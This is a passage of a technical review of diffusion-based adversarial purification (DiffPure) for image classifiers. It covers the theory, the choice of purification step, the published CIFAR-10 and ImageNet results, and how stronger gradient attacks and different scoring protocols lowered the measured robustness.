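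At this noise level, the distance bound is too loose to rule out a purifier that erases the picture completely. With 95% confidence, the bound's middle term is 27.4 on the [-1,1] scale, and adding the perturbation's length of about 3.5 brings the total to 31. A network that predicts the noise well has a score of length about 170 at step 100, so the last term adds at least another 18. Replacing a typical CIFAR-10 image with a plain grey square would move it by about 28.

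The next table gives the same quantities at other purification steps. The middle two columns are pairwise divergences in nats, and the last column is the middle term of the distance bound.

| Step t* | σ on [-1,1] | Full 8/255 attack | ℓ2 attack of 0.5 | Noise term of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 93 | 7.7 | 21 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 53 | 4.4 | 27 |
| 150 | 0.52 | 23 | 1.9 | 42 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 77 |
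| 500 | 3.4 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 277 |

The divergence is larger for larger images. If an attacker changes every value of a 256×256 photograph by 4/255, with pixels in [0,1], the divergence at step 150 is about 360 nats. Each value changes half as much as in the CIFAR-10 attack, but there are 64 times as many values.

Adding noise also does not affect the attack more than the rest of the image. The pairwise divergence is the squared distance divided by 2σ², so noise reduces every difference by the same factor. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by 0.5 in every value, with pixels in [-1,1], are about 64 times as far apart on this measure as a clean image and its attacked copy, and that ratio is the same at every step. Noise alone therefore cannot discard the perturbation and keep the picture, and DiffPure relies on the generative prior to do so.

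### What an ideal prior would do

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, derive what the reverse process would return if the score were exact. Starting from the scaled input √ᾱ_{t*} x_a, it draws the purified image from the distribution

$$P(\tilde x=x\mid x_a)\;\propto\;p(x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x_a\|^2}{2\sigma_{t^*}^2}\right),$$

where p(x) is the density of natural images. A likely output is therefore both natural and close to the input, and σ_{t*} sets how strictly it has to be close. The derivation is short. An exact reverse process has the same joint distribution as the forward process, so Bayes' rule applies, and the exponential is the probability that noise would carry x to the scaled input. The proof also needs some regularity conditions, such as a smooth data density with finite variance.

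DiffPure differs in that it adds noise before it starts the reversal, so x_a in the formula becomes x_a + σ_{t*}ε. The purified image is then a plausible original for a noisy copy of the input.

By this formula, closeness at step 100 favours the attacked image over the clean one by a factor of e^53 for the full 8/255 attack. The clean image is the more probable output only if its natural density under the prior is higher by more than that factor. With DiffPure's added noise, the exponent varies around 53 from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 10.

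Spread over an image's 3,072 values, a factor of e^53 comes to only 0.025 bits per value, whereas the models of Ho and colleagues needed about 3.7 bits per value to encode a CIFAR-10 image. A prior that gives the attacker's pattern even a slightly lower probability per value can therefore outweigh closeness. This comparison is only a rough guide because it weighs two single points, and an actual sample will not be exactly either of them.

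Xiao and colleagues also work out when the most probable output has the right label. Suppose that x′ is a natural image with a different label. The clean image x_0 beats x′ whenever

$$(x_a-x_0)^\top(x'-x_0)<\sigma_{t^*}^2\log\frac{p(x_0)}{p(x')}+\tfrac12\|x'-x_0\|^2.$$

If the two images are equally probable, an attacker has to push the input more than halfway from x_0 to x′. If x′ is more probable, the boundary moves towards x_0, and it moves further as the noise increases. Suppose again that the two images differ by 0.5 in every value, which puts the halfway point 13.9 away on the [-1,1] scale, and that x′ is e^100 times as probable. At step 100, the boundary moves by only 0.4. From about step 390, it is past x_0, so there is enough noise for the prior to make the purifier replace even the clean image with the more typical x′.

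A purified image can get the correct label without matching the original, as when an attacked picture of one dog comes back as a slightly different dog. Xiao and colleagues show that the safe region for a label is therefore the union of the safe regions around all the images with that label, which can be much larger than the region around x_0 alone.

All of this assumes an exact score. Xiao and colleagues bound the effect of score errors by an integral of the squared error, which resembles the training loss. However, their proof replaces an average over paths that start from the attacked input with an average over ordinary noised images, on which the network may be more accurate. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) object to the theory mainly because the network's errors can be exploited.

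### Choosing the purification step

The choice of t* is a compromise, because adding too little noise leaves the image so close to the attacked input that the perturbation remains, while adding too much causes the reverse process to generate content that was not in the picture. *NADD* (2026) calls the second failure purification error, meaning that the purified image no longer has the label of the original.

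Nie and colleagues varied t* on CIFAR-10 and found the expected pattern. Clean accuracy fell steadily as t* grew, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best value depended on the attack:

- 0.075 for ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5, with pixels in [0,1]
- 0.1 for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, with pixels in [0,1]
- 0.15 for spatial attacks, which shift pixels slightly instead of recolouring them

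(One sentence of the paper swaps the first two values, but its main tests and explanation fit this order.) A defender who does not know which attack to expect therefore cannot pick the best t* for it. Although the purifier can be trained without choosing an attack, the best tuning depends to some extent on which attack it will face.

Larger images needed more noise. Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.15 on ImageNet, and 0.4 or 0.5 on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution photographs of celebrities. The effect of extra noise also depended on the task. For a classifier that detects eyeglasses, increasing t* from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points and raised robust accuracy by 1.2 points. For one that detects smiles, clean accuracy fell by 2.2 points and robust accuracy rose by 3.4. Detecting a smile depends on finer details than detecting glasses, which may be why the extra noise lowered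 clean accuracy more.

The best t* also depends on how strong the test is. Li and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a stronger attack and a deterministic sampler that took five reverse steps:

| Purification step | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 92.38 | 91.21 | 91.01 | 89.84 | 89.45 | 87.89 |
| Robust accuracy (%) | 42.16 | 43.75 | 44.53 | 47.85 | 48.43 | 49.02 |

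Robust accuracy was still rising at step 150, so step 100 was not the best choice against this attack. From one end of the table to the other, accuracy falls by 4.5 points on clean images and rises by 6.9 points on attacked ones. Step 150 therefore gives more correct answers overall only if at least two in five inputs are adversarial.

Nie and colleagues also tried drawing t* at random for each image. Drawing it from within 0.015 of 0.1 raised the average robust accuracy from 70.64% to 72.14%, but the results varied more between runs. Widening the range to within 0.025 of 0.1 lowered the average to 69.21%.

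### The results as first published

The 2022 results made DiffPure look better than adversarial training. Stronger attacks have since reduced the main CIFAR-10 figure from about 70% to about 46%, and Kassis and colleagues report less than 17.19% when they test each image with many random purifications. The 2022 results are outdated, but they still matter because researchers did much of the later work to explain or correct them.

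Nie and colleagues attacked the whole system, including the purifier, with AutoAttack. They computed gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second SDE instead of storing every step in memory, and averaged them over 20 random runs. The table compares DiffPure with the best adversarially trained model in their comparison that used the same type of classifier and no extra training data. Perturbation limits are for pixel values in [0,1], and accuracies are percentages.

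| Test | Classifier | t* | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, robust | Adv. training, clean | Adv. training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.1 | 89.02 | 70.64 | 87.50 | 65.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.075 | 91.03 | 78.58 | 91.79 | 78.32 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 67.79 | 40.93 | 64.02 | 37.89 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | DeiT-S | 0.15 | 73.63 | 43.18 | 66.50 | 35.50 |

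DiffPure's lead was clear for ℓ∞ attacks and negligible for ℓ2 attacks. Its robust accuracies come from only 512 test images, because attacking a purifier takes so much computation. With that many images, a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about two points, so the three-point lead with ResNet-50 is weak evidence on its own. Nie and colleagues reran most of the competing models on the same 512 images and got accuracies usually within 1.5 points of the published ones.

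DiffPure's biggest advantage was against attack types not used in adversarial training. The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 classifier, t* = 0.125 and pixels in [0,1]. The ℓ2 limit is 1.0, twice the usual one.

| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 1.0 | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial training on ℓ2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
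| Adversarial training on spatial attacks | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| DiffPure | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

Each adversarially trained model did well only on the attack it had trained on or a closely related one. DiffPure beat all three on every attack, although it beat the model trained on spatial attacks by just one point on those attacks. Methods designed to withstand unseen attacks did better than ordinary adversarial training, but DiffPure beat the best of them by 30 points on ℓ∞, 36 on ℓ2 and 5.4 on spatial attacks.

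To compare DiffPure with earlier purifiers, Nie and colleagues used the BPDA attack with EOT, which only approximates the purifier's gradients. On CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 and pixels in [0,1], DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 81.40%, compared with about 70% for the purifier of Yoon and colleagues and 55% for that of Hill and colleagues. The same DiffPure system had a robust accuracy of 70.64% against AutoAttack using gradients from the adjoint method, so BPDA with EOT had overestimated its robustness by nearly 11 points.

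Nie and colleagues checked DiffPure for gradient masking using Square Attack, a black-box method that needs no gradients. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.42% under Square Attack, well above the 70.64% under AutoAttack, and they took this as evidence that gradient masking was not protecting the defence. However, the check can detect only a white-box attack that is weaker than the black-box one, so it could not show that their white-box attack was as strong as possible, and later attacks were stronger.

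They also tried attacking the diffusion model alone, ignoring the classifier and pushing the purified image as far as possible from the input. This left accuracy at 85.04%, so it was much less effective than using the same attack method on the whole system, which left accuracy at 75.91%. Evidently, a large change to the purified image fools the classifier only if it is in a direction that affects the label.

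### Random and deterministic reversal

One experiment in the original paper suggested that randomness was responsible for much of the robustness. Nie and colleagues kept the diffusion model, classifier and attack the same, and changed only how they got from the input to the purified image:

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse SDE, with fresh noise | 89.02 | 70.64 |
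| Probability flow ODE, no fresh noise | 90.79 | 39.86 |
| Langevin sampling | 87.36 | 38.54 |

The ODE version still adds random noise in the forward process, so the 31-point difference comes only from the noise in the reverse process. Nie and colleagues suggested that a deterministic reversal makes the defence easier to attack. Langevin sampling does add fresh noise, but it uses only the score for clean images, and they thought this made it worse at handling noisy or perturbed ones.

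The SDE may outperform the ODE because its extra noise moves more attacked images back to the right class, or only because the noise prevents the attacker from finding a good perturbation. The gap would shrink as attacks improved only in the second case. Under the stronger attack of Li and colleagues, random reversal in 100 steps kept 45.83% accuracy and deterministic reversal kept 41.21%. Most of the gap had disappeared, which favours the second explanation. Liu and Wei likewise attribute part of the measured robustness to randomness that misleads the attacker, and the rest to the way purification compresses differences between images.

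### Time and colour

Nie and colleagues name speed as the first of two main limitations. On one V100 graphics card, classifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.055 seconds without purification and 10.56 seconds with t* = 0.1, about 190 times as long. An ImageNet image took 17.14 seconds with t* = 0.15. The time grows in proportion to t*. They concluded that the method was unsuitable for real-time use.

Faster samplers have largely removed this obstacle. Li and colleagues found that with the deterministic DDIM sampler, a single reverse step gave 91.80% clean and 41.41% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.50% and 41.21% for 100 steps. With the random DDPM sampler, however, clean accuracy fell from 90.49% with 100 steps to 68.75% with five and 17.58% with one.

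Second, Nie and colleagues report that DiffPure cannot defend against corruptions that change an image's colours, because diffusion models are sensitive to them. One likely reason, according to the theory, is that a tint applied to the whole picture is a large change in ℓ2 distance, and averaging over many pixels reveals it even under heavy noise. A tinted photograph can also be a natural image, in which case the prior does little to correct it.

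## Why measured robustness fell under stronger tests

Later tests measured lower robust accuracy than the 70.64% published for DiffPure, for two reasons. They used better gradients, which made the attack stronger and corrected a measurement error. Some researchers also purified each attacked image several times and counted it as a failure if any run failed, which assumes a different kind of attacker.

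Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, with pixels in [0,1].

### Why a long random reversal is hard to test

A white-box attack needs the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the input pixels. For an ordinary classifier, backpropagation computes this gradient by storing each layer's output during the forward pass, then applying the chain rule backwards through the layers. DiffPure calls its denoising network 100 times before classifying an input. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, point out that this makes the computation thousands of layers deep, so the gradient can shrink towards zero or grow extremely large.

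Memory use also grows in proportion to the number of steps. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) measured this in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, using an energy-based purifier that takes 1,500 steps. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of graphics memory beyond 150 steps.

The purifier also draws new noise in every run, so one run gives a noisy estimate of the average gradient. Averaging N runs divides the variance by N. Kassis and colleagues repeated such estimates for one CIFAR-10 image and found that averaging more runs made the estimates more consistent, up to about 64 runs. Earlier tests had typically averaged 10 to 20 runs.

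The classifier's label can also change from run to run. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) purified each attacked image ten times with DiffPure. For 46.3% of the images, the classifier was right in some runs and wrong in others, so whether the attack succeeded depended on the random noise used in purification.

### Ways to compute the gradient

Researchers have used five techniques, often in combination:

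- EOT reduces the noise by averaging over runs, but it still needs some way to get a gradient for each run.
- BPDA, which leaves the purifier out of the gradient, is cheap but ignores how the purifier responds to changes in the input.
- The adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation to save memory, is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.
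- A surrogate process replaces the 100 reverse steps with a few larger ones, so that backpropagation fits in memory. The tester uses it only to find the perturbation, then scores the result on the full purifier.
- Checkpointing stores only the image at each step and recomputes the network's internal values one step at a time on the way back. The gradient is exact, and the main cost is running the purifier forward a second time.

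### DiffPure and GDMP with better gradients

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked DiffPure using PGD with EOT and compared two ways of computing the gradients. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with direct backpropagation through a surrogate process. The defence was the same, so the 27.5-point difference came from the gradients.

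Accuracy fell even more for GDMP, a purifier that guides the reverse process towards the input image. It was 75.59% under BPDA and 24.06% with surrogate gradients.

Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack, which left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy, was weaker than PGD. They therefore recommended PGD with EOT for testing purifiers. The choice of attack may matter less when the gradients are exact. Du and colleagues used exact gradients and measured 43.53% accuracy under PGD and 45.69% under APGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack.

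Kang and colleagues tried to solve vanishing gradients by changing the attack's objective. Their attack, DiffAttack, adds an objective that pushes the images in the reverse process away from their counterparts in the forward process, which gives the attack a signal at intermediate steps. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. With exact gradients and the ordinary objective, Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05% on 256 images. The standard error is about three points, so the extra objective had no clear advantage.

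Li and colleagues used checkpointing and measured robustness of 45.83%. They then tested whether an attack using more computation would lower that figure. Averaging twice as many random runs gave 45.64%, and taking twice as many attack steps gave 46.16%, both within the variation between repeated tests. This stability suggests the figure is reliable, because a figure that keeps falling with more computation is still too high. They also reran the earlier protocols and obtained 71.29% with Nie and colleagues' protocol and 51.13% with Lee and Kim's.

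These are the main results for DiffPure when each final attacked image is purified once:

| Test | Gradient method | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Adjoint | 74.38 |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Surrogate process | 46.84 |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Checkpointing | 45.83 |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 version | Checkpointing | 48.05 |
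| Du and colleagues, 2026 (APGD) | Checkpointing | 45.69 |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 (PGD) | Checkpointing | 43.53 |

Several groups using separate code now agree on DiffPure's robust accuracy to within about five points, which is good evidence that the original figure was roughly 25 points too high. The correction also reverses the comparison with adversarial training, since the best adversarially trained model in the original comparison had a robust accuracy of 65.24%, about 20 points above DiffPure's corrected figure.

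Purification can even weaken a classifier that is already robust. Wang and colleagues placed DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier whose robust accuracy was 60.0% on its own. With DiffPure added, robust accuracy under their strongest attack averaged 51.75% over ten runs.

The fall was much smaller for ℓ2 attacks. With a limit of 0.5 and pixels in [0,1], Lee and Kim measured robust accuracy of 79.45%, almost the same as the published 78.58%, and Du and colleagues measured 70.00%. On ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 and a ResNet-50 classifier, robust accuracy fell from the published 40.93% to 24% on a sample of 100 images.

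BPDA had also made the older energy-based purifier of Hill and colleagues look robust. Du and colleagues retrained it with a smoother activation function and averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 runs. They measured 49.80% accuracy under BPDA but 6.08% with exact gradients.

### Exact methods with faulty code

Checkpointing is exact only if the recomputed steps match the ones the purifier took. Kassis and colleagues found that rounding could prevent this. A widely used SDE solver and the checkpointing code can store the time variable in different formats, so the network receives slightly different times when the steps are recomputed. The discrepancies accumulate over the reversal. For one CIFAR-10 image and DiffPure's usual 100 steps, the resulting error was as large as the gradient.

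GDMP's guidance compares the image being purified with the original input at every step, so the input affects the output through many direct routes. Earlier attacks left these routes out of the gradient. An attack that included them reduced GDMP's accuracy to 19.53% with one run per image.

Such faults make a defence look stronger without producing an error message. Kassis and colleagues guard against them by checking that every recomputed image is identical to the stored one. Du and colleagues compared their checkpointed gradients with exact ones and found that they agreed to within about one part in a million.

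Researchers still disagree about whether averaging gradients is the right approach. Wang and colleagues argue that different runs can be vulnerable to different perturbations, so their gradients partly cancel when averaged. Their attack, DiffHammer, therefore gives more weight to runs that appear to share a weakness. In their tests, it lowered DiffPure's average accuracy over ten runs to 42.54%, while PGD lowered it to 52.73%.

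Kassis and colleagues object that DiffHammer's code uses one step size for the forward steps and another for the gradients. They reimplemented it with exact gradients and scored each image by its most common label over ten runs. On DiffPure, their version beat the ordinary attack by only three images in 256, and on GDMP it did clearly worse. Its lead on DiffPure was larger, at 18 images, when one failure in ten runs was enough to count as a loss. These results do not settle whether conflicting gradients are a serious problem.

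### One purification or several

Suppose the classifier labels an attacked image correctly with probability s in any one run. If the attacker submits the image M times and the runs are independent, the classifier is correct every time with probability s^M. When s is 90%, the probability that it is correct in all of ten runs is only about 35%.

Two purifiers with the same average single-run accuracy can differ in how well they withstand repeated submissions. If a purifier always protects the same 42% of images, its accuracy is still 42% after ten submissions. If it instead protects each image independently with probability 0.42 on every submission, almost no images survive all ten. DiffPure falls between these extremes. Under DiffHammer, its accuracy was 42.54% on average and 22.66% when any failure in ten submissions counted as a loss.

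Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of robustness to M submissions requires at least M test runs per image. With fewer runs, the standard estimate is too high on average. They calculate that testing DiffPure once per image overstated its robustness to ten submissions by 17.9 points.

A single-run robustness figure is misleading when an attacker can retry. A login screen might allow ten attempts before locking the account, and one success may be enough. Kassis and colleagues give spam and phishing filters as examples where an attacker may be able to retry without limit.

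Single-run scoring is fair when the attacker has only one chance, or when the question is what share of attacked inputs the system will classify correctly. One run is weak evidence about a particular image, but the average over many images is an unbiased estimate of single-submission accuracy, so Kassis and colleagues go too far in calling single-run scoring statistically invalid. The estimate does need a large enough sample to be precise. In three trials on the same 60 images, Du and colleagues got single-run accuracies of 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%.

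Counting an image as a failure if any run misclassifies it also includes errors not caused by an attack. Wang and colleagues found that DiffPure classified 90.98% of clean images correctly in an average run, but only 76.56% correctly in all ten. The drop from 76.56% to 22.66% under attack is therefore the relevant measure of the attack's effect when the attacker has ten attempts.

### When the test counts a success

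Kassis and colleagues report the lowest figures for DiffPure. They tested 256 images with a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16, and ran AutoAttack with exact gradients for up to 100 iterations. Robust accuracy was 17.19% when a single failure in ten runs was enough to count an image as a loss. Their corrected versions of DiffAttack and DiffHammer gave 15.63% and 10.16%, but they regard differences of this size as noise.

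However, they purified the image ten times at every iteration and stopped at the first failure, so an image could go through up to 1,000 purifications rather than the ten in the protocol's name. An image with a constant 0.1% chance of failure per run would fail at least once in 1,000 runs 63% of the time. An attacker would benefit from all these chances only if they could submit every intermediate image to the real system. If they searched offline, the defender would draw new noise for the final submission, and the lucky failure might not happen again.

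Kassis and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem. They attacked the same system for 20 iterations, purified the final image 20 times, and counted the defense as failing if any of the 20 results was misclassified. Accuracy was 35.16%, about twice as high, though the shorter attack may explain some of the difference.

Du and colleagues warn that recording success during an attack can overstate the attack's strength. Their method, MEFA, separates the attack from the scoring by saving the attacked images first, then purifying them again with fresh noise. When they scored DiffAttack's images this way, DiffPure's accuracy was 55.49% with one run and 61.57% with 50 runs, compared with the published 46.88%.

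MEFA's own attack was more effective under the same scoring. With the classifier's outputs averaged over 50 runs, DiffPure's accuracy was 42.75% against APGD and 41.76% against PGD. A similar purifier that uses the discrete steps of a DDPM scored 35.29% against APGD. These are probably the best current estimates of how robust the defences are when chance has little effect on the result, but they are still upper bounds.

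### What majority voting restores

A defender can also use repeated runs. In majority voting, the system purifies several copies of the input with different noise, classifies each one and returns the most common label. Kassis and colleagues compared this with counting any failure, using AutoAttack and WideResNet-70-16 throughout:

| Runs per image | DiffPure, any failure | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, any failure | GDMP, majority |
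|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16 | 35.16 | 8.59 | 8.59 |
| 10 | 17.19 | 39.45 | 7.03 | 16.80 |
| 128 | 17.58 | 47.72 | 5.47 | 32.81 |

All entries are robust accuracies in per cent, measured during the attack. Voting also raised DiffPure's accuracy on clean images from 89.06% with one purified copy to 92.19% with 128. The copies can be purified in parallel. On an A100 graphics card, purification took 5.29 seconds for one copy, 6.54 for ten and 26.53 for 128.

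Voting removes most of the benefit of resubmitting an image, because the majority label rarely changes between large votes. Voting does not necessarily improve on the average single run, because it makes the correct label more certain only when an image is classified correctly in more than half of its runs, and makes the wrong label more certain when that share is below half.

Du and colleagues' results show both effects. Averaging 50 runs instead of using one, which works much like a vote, lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 45.69% to 42.75% under their ℓ∞ attack with APGD but raised it from 70.00% to 77.65% under their ℓ2 attack. The large gains in the table above therefore partly reflect the scoring method, since a chance misclassification in one run can end the attack under single-run scoring but is unlikely to change a vote of 128.

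Kassis and colleagues also defeated majority voting, using a different type of perturbation that does not have to stay within the 8/255 limit.

### Whether attacks act on the score network

The usual explanation for DiffPure's robustness is that the reverse process moves any input back towards natural images. Kassis and colleagues argue that this explanation fails under a gradient attack because the attack targets the score network. According to their theorem, the attack optimises the whole reverse process to produce images that the classifier mislabels.

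The argument starts from the attacker's goal. Let f_y(x̃) be the probability that the classifier gives to the true label y for a purified image x̃, and let p(x̃ | x) be the distribution of purified images for the input x. The attacker wants to increase the average of 1 − f_y(x̃), and its gradient has two equivalent forms:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E[1-f_y(\tilde x)]=\int\big(1-f_y(\tilde x)\big)\,\nabla_x\,p(\tilde x\mid x)\,d\tilde x=-\,\mathbb E\left[\Big(\frac{\partial\tilde x}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla f_y(\tilde x)\right].$$

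In the first form, the classifier's label for each possible output is fixed, and the attack works only by making misclassified outputs more likely. Kassis and colleagues base their conclusion on this form. In practice, an attack computes the second form, which includes the classifier's gradient, so it uses both networks. The claim that the attack targets the score network "rather than the classifier" therefore depends on which form one chooses.

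The theorem also describes the attack as modifying the score network's parameters, although the trained weights do not change. Its notation treats the network's response to each input as a separate set of parameters, so changing the input counts as changing the parameters.

The same equation holds for any random preprocessing step that is smooth enough to differentiate. It would hold for a defence that only added Gaussian noise, which has no score network to attack, and for a purifier with a perfect score, since the distribution of its outputs still depends on the input. The theorem therefore cannot show that errors in the score network cause the failures, or how far an attacker can shift the outputs within a given limit.

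The theorem gives a good reason not to treat the purifier as a fixed filter in front of the real target. An attack has to account for how the purifier responds to the input, which BPDA does not do. The experiments support this more strongly than the theorem. With one purification per image, Du and colleagues measured 80.39% accuracy for DiffPure under BPDA and 43.53% under PGD with exact gradients.

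## What purification does to an image

The usual explanation of purification is that noise drowns out the perturbation and the reverse process then restores a clean image. *NADD* (2026) still describes the result as a natural image without the adversarial noise. Liu and Wei tested this explanation on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using Ho and colleagues' trained network and starting the reverse process at step 100. Below, CIFAR-10 attacks have an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and distances are for pixels in [0,1] unless stated otherwise.

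### Purified images end up further from the original

Liu and Wei attacked each image, purified it, and compared the result with the clean original. They used a DDPM, a DDIM, and a "reverse-only" purifier that runs the DDPM reversal without adding noise first. They measured distances and structural similarity (SSIM), a score that is based on local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images.

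| Purifier | ℓ2 distance, before → after | ℓ∞ distance, before → after | SSIM, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 1.08 → 3.64 | 0.031 → 0.316 | 0.965 → 0.796 |
| Reverse-only | 1.15 → 3.08 | 0.031 → 0.270 | 0.965 → 0.837 |
| DDIM | 1.08 → 2.81 | 0.031 → 0.242 | 0.964 → 0.869 |

Purifying an attacked image with the DDPM leaves it more than three times as far from the original as the attack did. The largest change to a single colour value grows from 8 pixel levels to about 80. On ImageNet, the ℓ2 distance from the original rises from about 3.5 to 17.7.

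The forward process moves the CIFAR-10 image to a distance of 9.0, and the reverse process brings it only partway back. Random noise of the same size as the attack gave almost the same result, with distances of 1.00 before purification and 3.60 after. The purifier moved images closer to the original only when they started far away. For example, when random noise put an image at an ℓ2 distance of 16.1, purification reduced the distance to 9.3.

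Even a perfect diffusion model would change a clean image. Given a noisy copy of the image, an exact reverse process draws one plausible original at random. The true original is another draw from the same distribution. The expected squared distance between the two draws is twice the lowest mean squared error any denoiser can achieve. Interpolating between the denoising errors that Gagneux and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 gives a distance of about 3.5 at step 100, close to what Liu and Wei found.

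Purification may remove an attack even though it does not bring the image closer to the original. A purifier could erase the adversarial perturbation completely while introducing larger changes of its own. Most of those changes are harmless, since the classifier still labels about 86% of purified clean images correctly.

Purification reduced the FID between attacked and clean images, but a lower FID did not mean more robustness. The reduction fits a weaker version of the usual explanation, which is about whole sets of images and is consistent with DiffPure's theorem on converging distributions. Between steps 20 and 150, however, the reverse-only purifier's FID worsened from 0.150 to 0.201, while its accuracy under attack with the noise held fixed rose from 3.5% to 43.0%. Liu and Wei also compared images using CLIP, a network that gives similar vectors to images with similar content. By that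 measure, the DDPM brought attacked images closer to their originals at steps 10 to 50 but moved them farther away at steps 100 and 150, where it was most robust.

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed every colour value of an image by 16/255 up or down at random, purified the result, and repeated this with five random patterns. They then compared each output with the purified version of the unchanged image, averaging ten runs each time. At some locations the output moved by no more than 2/255, so the purifier had cancelled the change. More often, the output moved in the same direction whichever way the input had moved. They conclude that purifiers tend to smooth or redirect perturbations and rarely reverse them.

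This agrees with the distance measurements, but the method probably overstates the effect for diffusion purifiers. All five comparisons share one baseline, so a random error in it shifts them all in the same direction. Liu and Wei's ImageNet distances correspond to roughly 11 pixel levels per value. An average of ten such runs could still be off by three levels, which is more than the threshold of two.

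### Holding the purifier's noise fixed

The purifier's random noise affects the output much more than the attacker's perturbation does. Liu and Wei purified the same image with different noise and found that the resulting changes had an average correlation of 0.22. When they kept the noise the same and perturbed the image in different ways, the correlation was 0.93. By their estimate, the noise contributes about 170 times as much variance to the output as small perturbations of the input do.

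They therefore split measured robustness into two parts. The first is the accuracy that remains when the attacker knows exactly which noise the purifier will use. They measured this by fixing the random seeds so that the attack and the test used the same noise, which makes the purifier a deterministic function. The second is the accuracy the defence gains when the noise is unknown to the attacker.

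The next table shows the DDPM's accuracy under PGD. The middle column gives the cosine similarity between each perturbation and the one an attacker finds when they know the test noise, where 1 means the same direction and 0 unrelated directions.

| Noise used to build the attack | Similarity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed sample, different from the test | 0.08 | 77.4 |
| Fresh noise at each step | – | 71.9 |
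| Average over 15 samples (EOT) | 0.17 | 59.3 |
| The same noise as in the test | 1 | 23.7 |

Clean accuracy was 86% with or without fixed noise. On 200 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, fixing the noise lowered accuracy under attack from 63.7% to 29.5%. The attack used approximate gradients from BPDA because exact gradients required too much computation, so a better attack would probably lower both figures.

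Liu and Wei explain that EOT leaves such a large gap because it looks for a perturbation that works well on average over the noise, but the test uses one particular sample. They compare this to a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds a perturbation for one model and uses it on another.

They also offer a geometric model of the gap. Suppose that the classifier makes a mistake only when a perturbation reaches a length γ along one bad direction, and that other directions have no effect. A perturbation of length ε whose cosine similarity with the bad direction is ρ reaches only ρε along it, so it succeeds when

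$$\rho>\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}.$$

In this model, the successful directions form a cap on the sphere of all directions. With a similarity of 0.17, an attacker has only 17% of the permitted length in the adversarial direction. Liu and Wei tested the model on the classifier without a purifier by gradually turning perturbations from random directions towards the adversarial one. For most images, accuracy dropped abruptly at some angle, as expected if successful directions form a cap. On the purifier, attacks with higher similarity also did more damage, but none had a similarity between 0.2 and 1. Liu and Wei also found signs that attacks exploit curvature in the classifier's boundary, so direction does not fully explain their success.

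A separate study reached a similar result. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, attacked a DDPM purifier on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images and varied which noise the attacker knew:

| Noise known to the attacker | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27 |
| Forward process only | 45.41 |
| Reverse process only | 35.25 |
| Both | 16.80 |

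Knowing only the forward noise barely helps an attacker, because the unknown reverse noise still makes the best attack direction hard to find. A DDIM purifier has no reverse noise, and it lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the forward noise.

Liu and Wei report higher accuracies than Liu and colleagues, both with fixed noise and with EOT, perhaps because their attack took smaller steps. Its 40 steps could move a pixel value by about 11/255 in total before the limit applied, while the 20 steps of Liu and colleagues could move it by 40/255. Liu and Wei's 59.3% is also well above the 44% to 48% that other groups measured for DiffPure with exact gradients, so part of the gap they attribute to randomness may come from a weak attack.

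### Whether hidden randomness is real protection

Liu and Wei call the gain from unknown noise gradient masking, meaning that the defence makes good attack directions hard to find without removing them. But an attacker who cannot predict the noise really does face a harder problem. Let c(δ, ξ) be 1 if the classifier is right when the attacker uses perturbation δ and the purifier uses noise ξ, and 0 otherwise. Then

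$$\mathbb E_\xi\Big[\min_\delta c(\delta,\xi)\Big]\;\le\;\min_\delta\,\mathbb E_\xi\big[c(\delta,\xi)\big].$$

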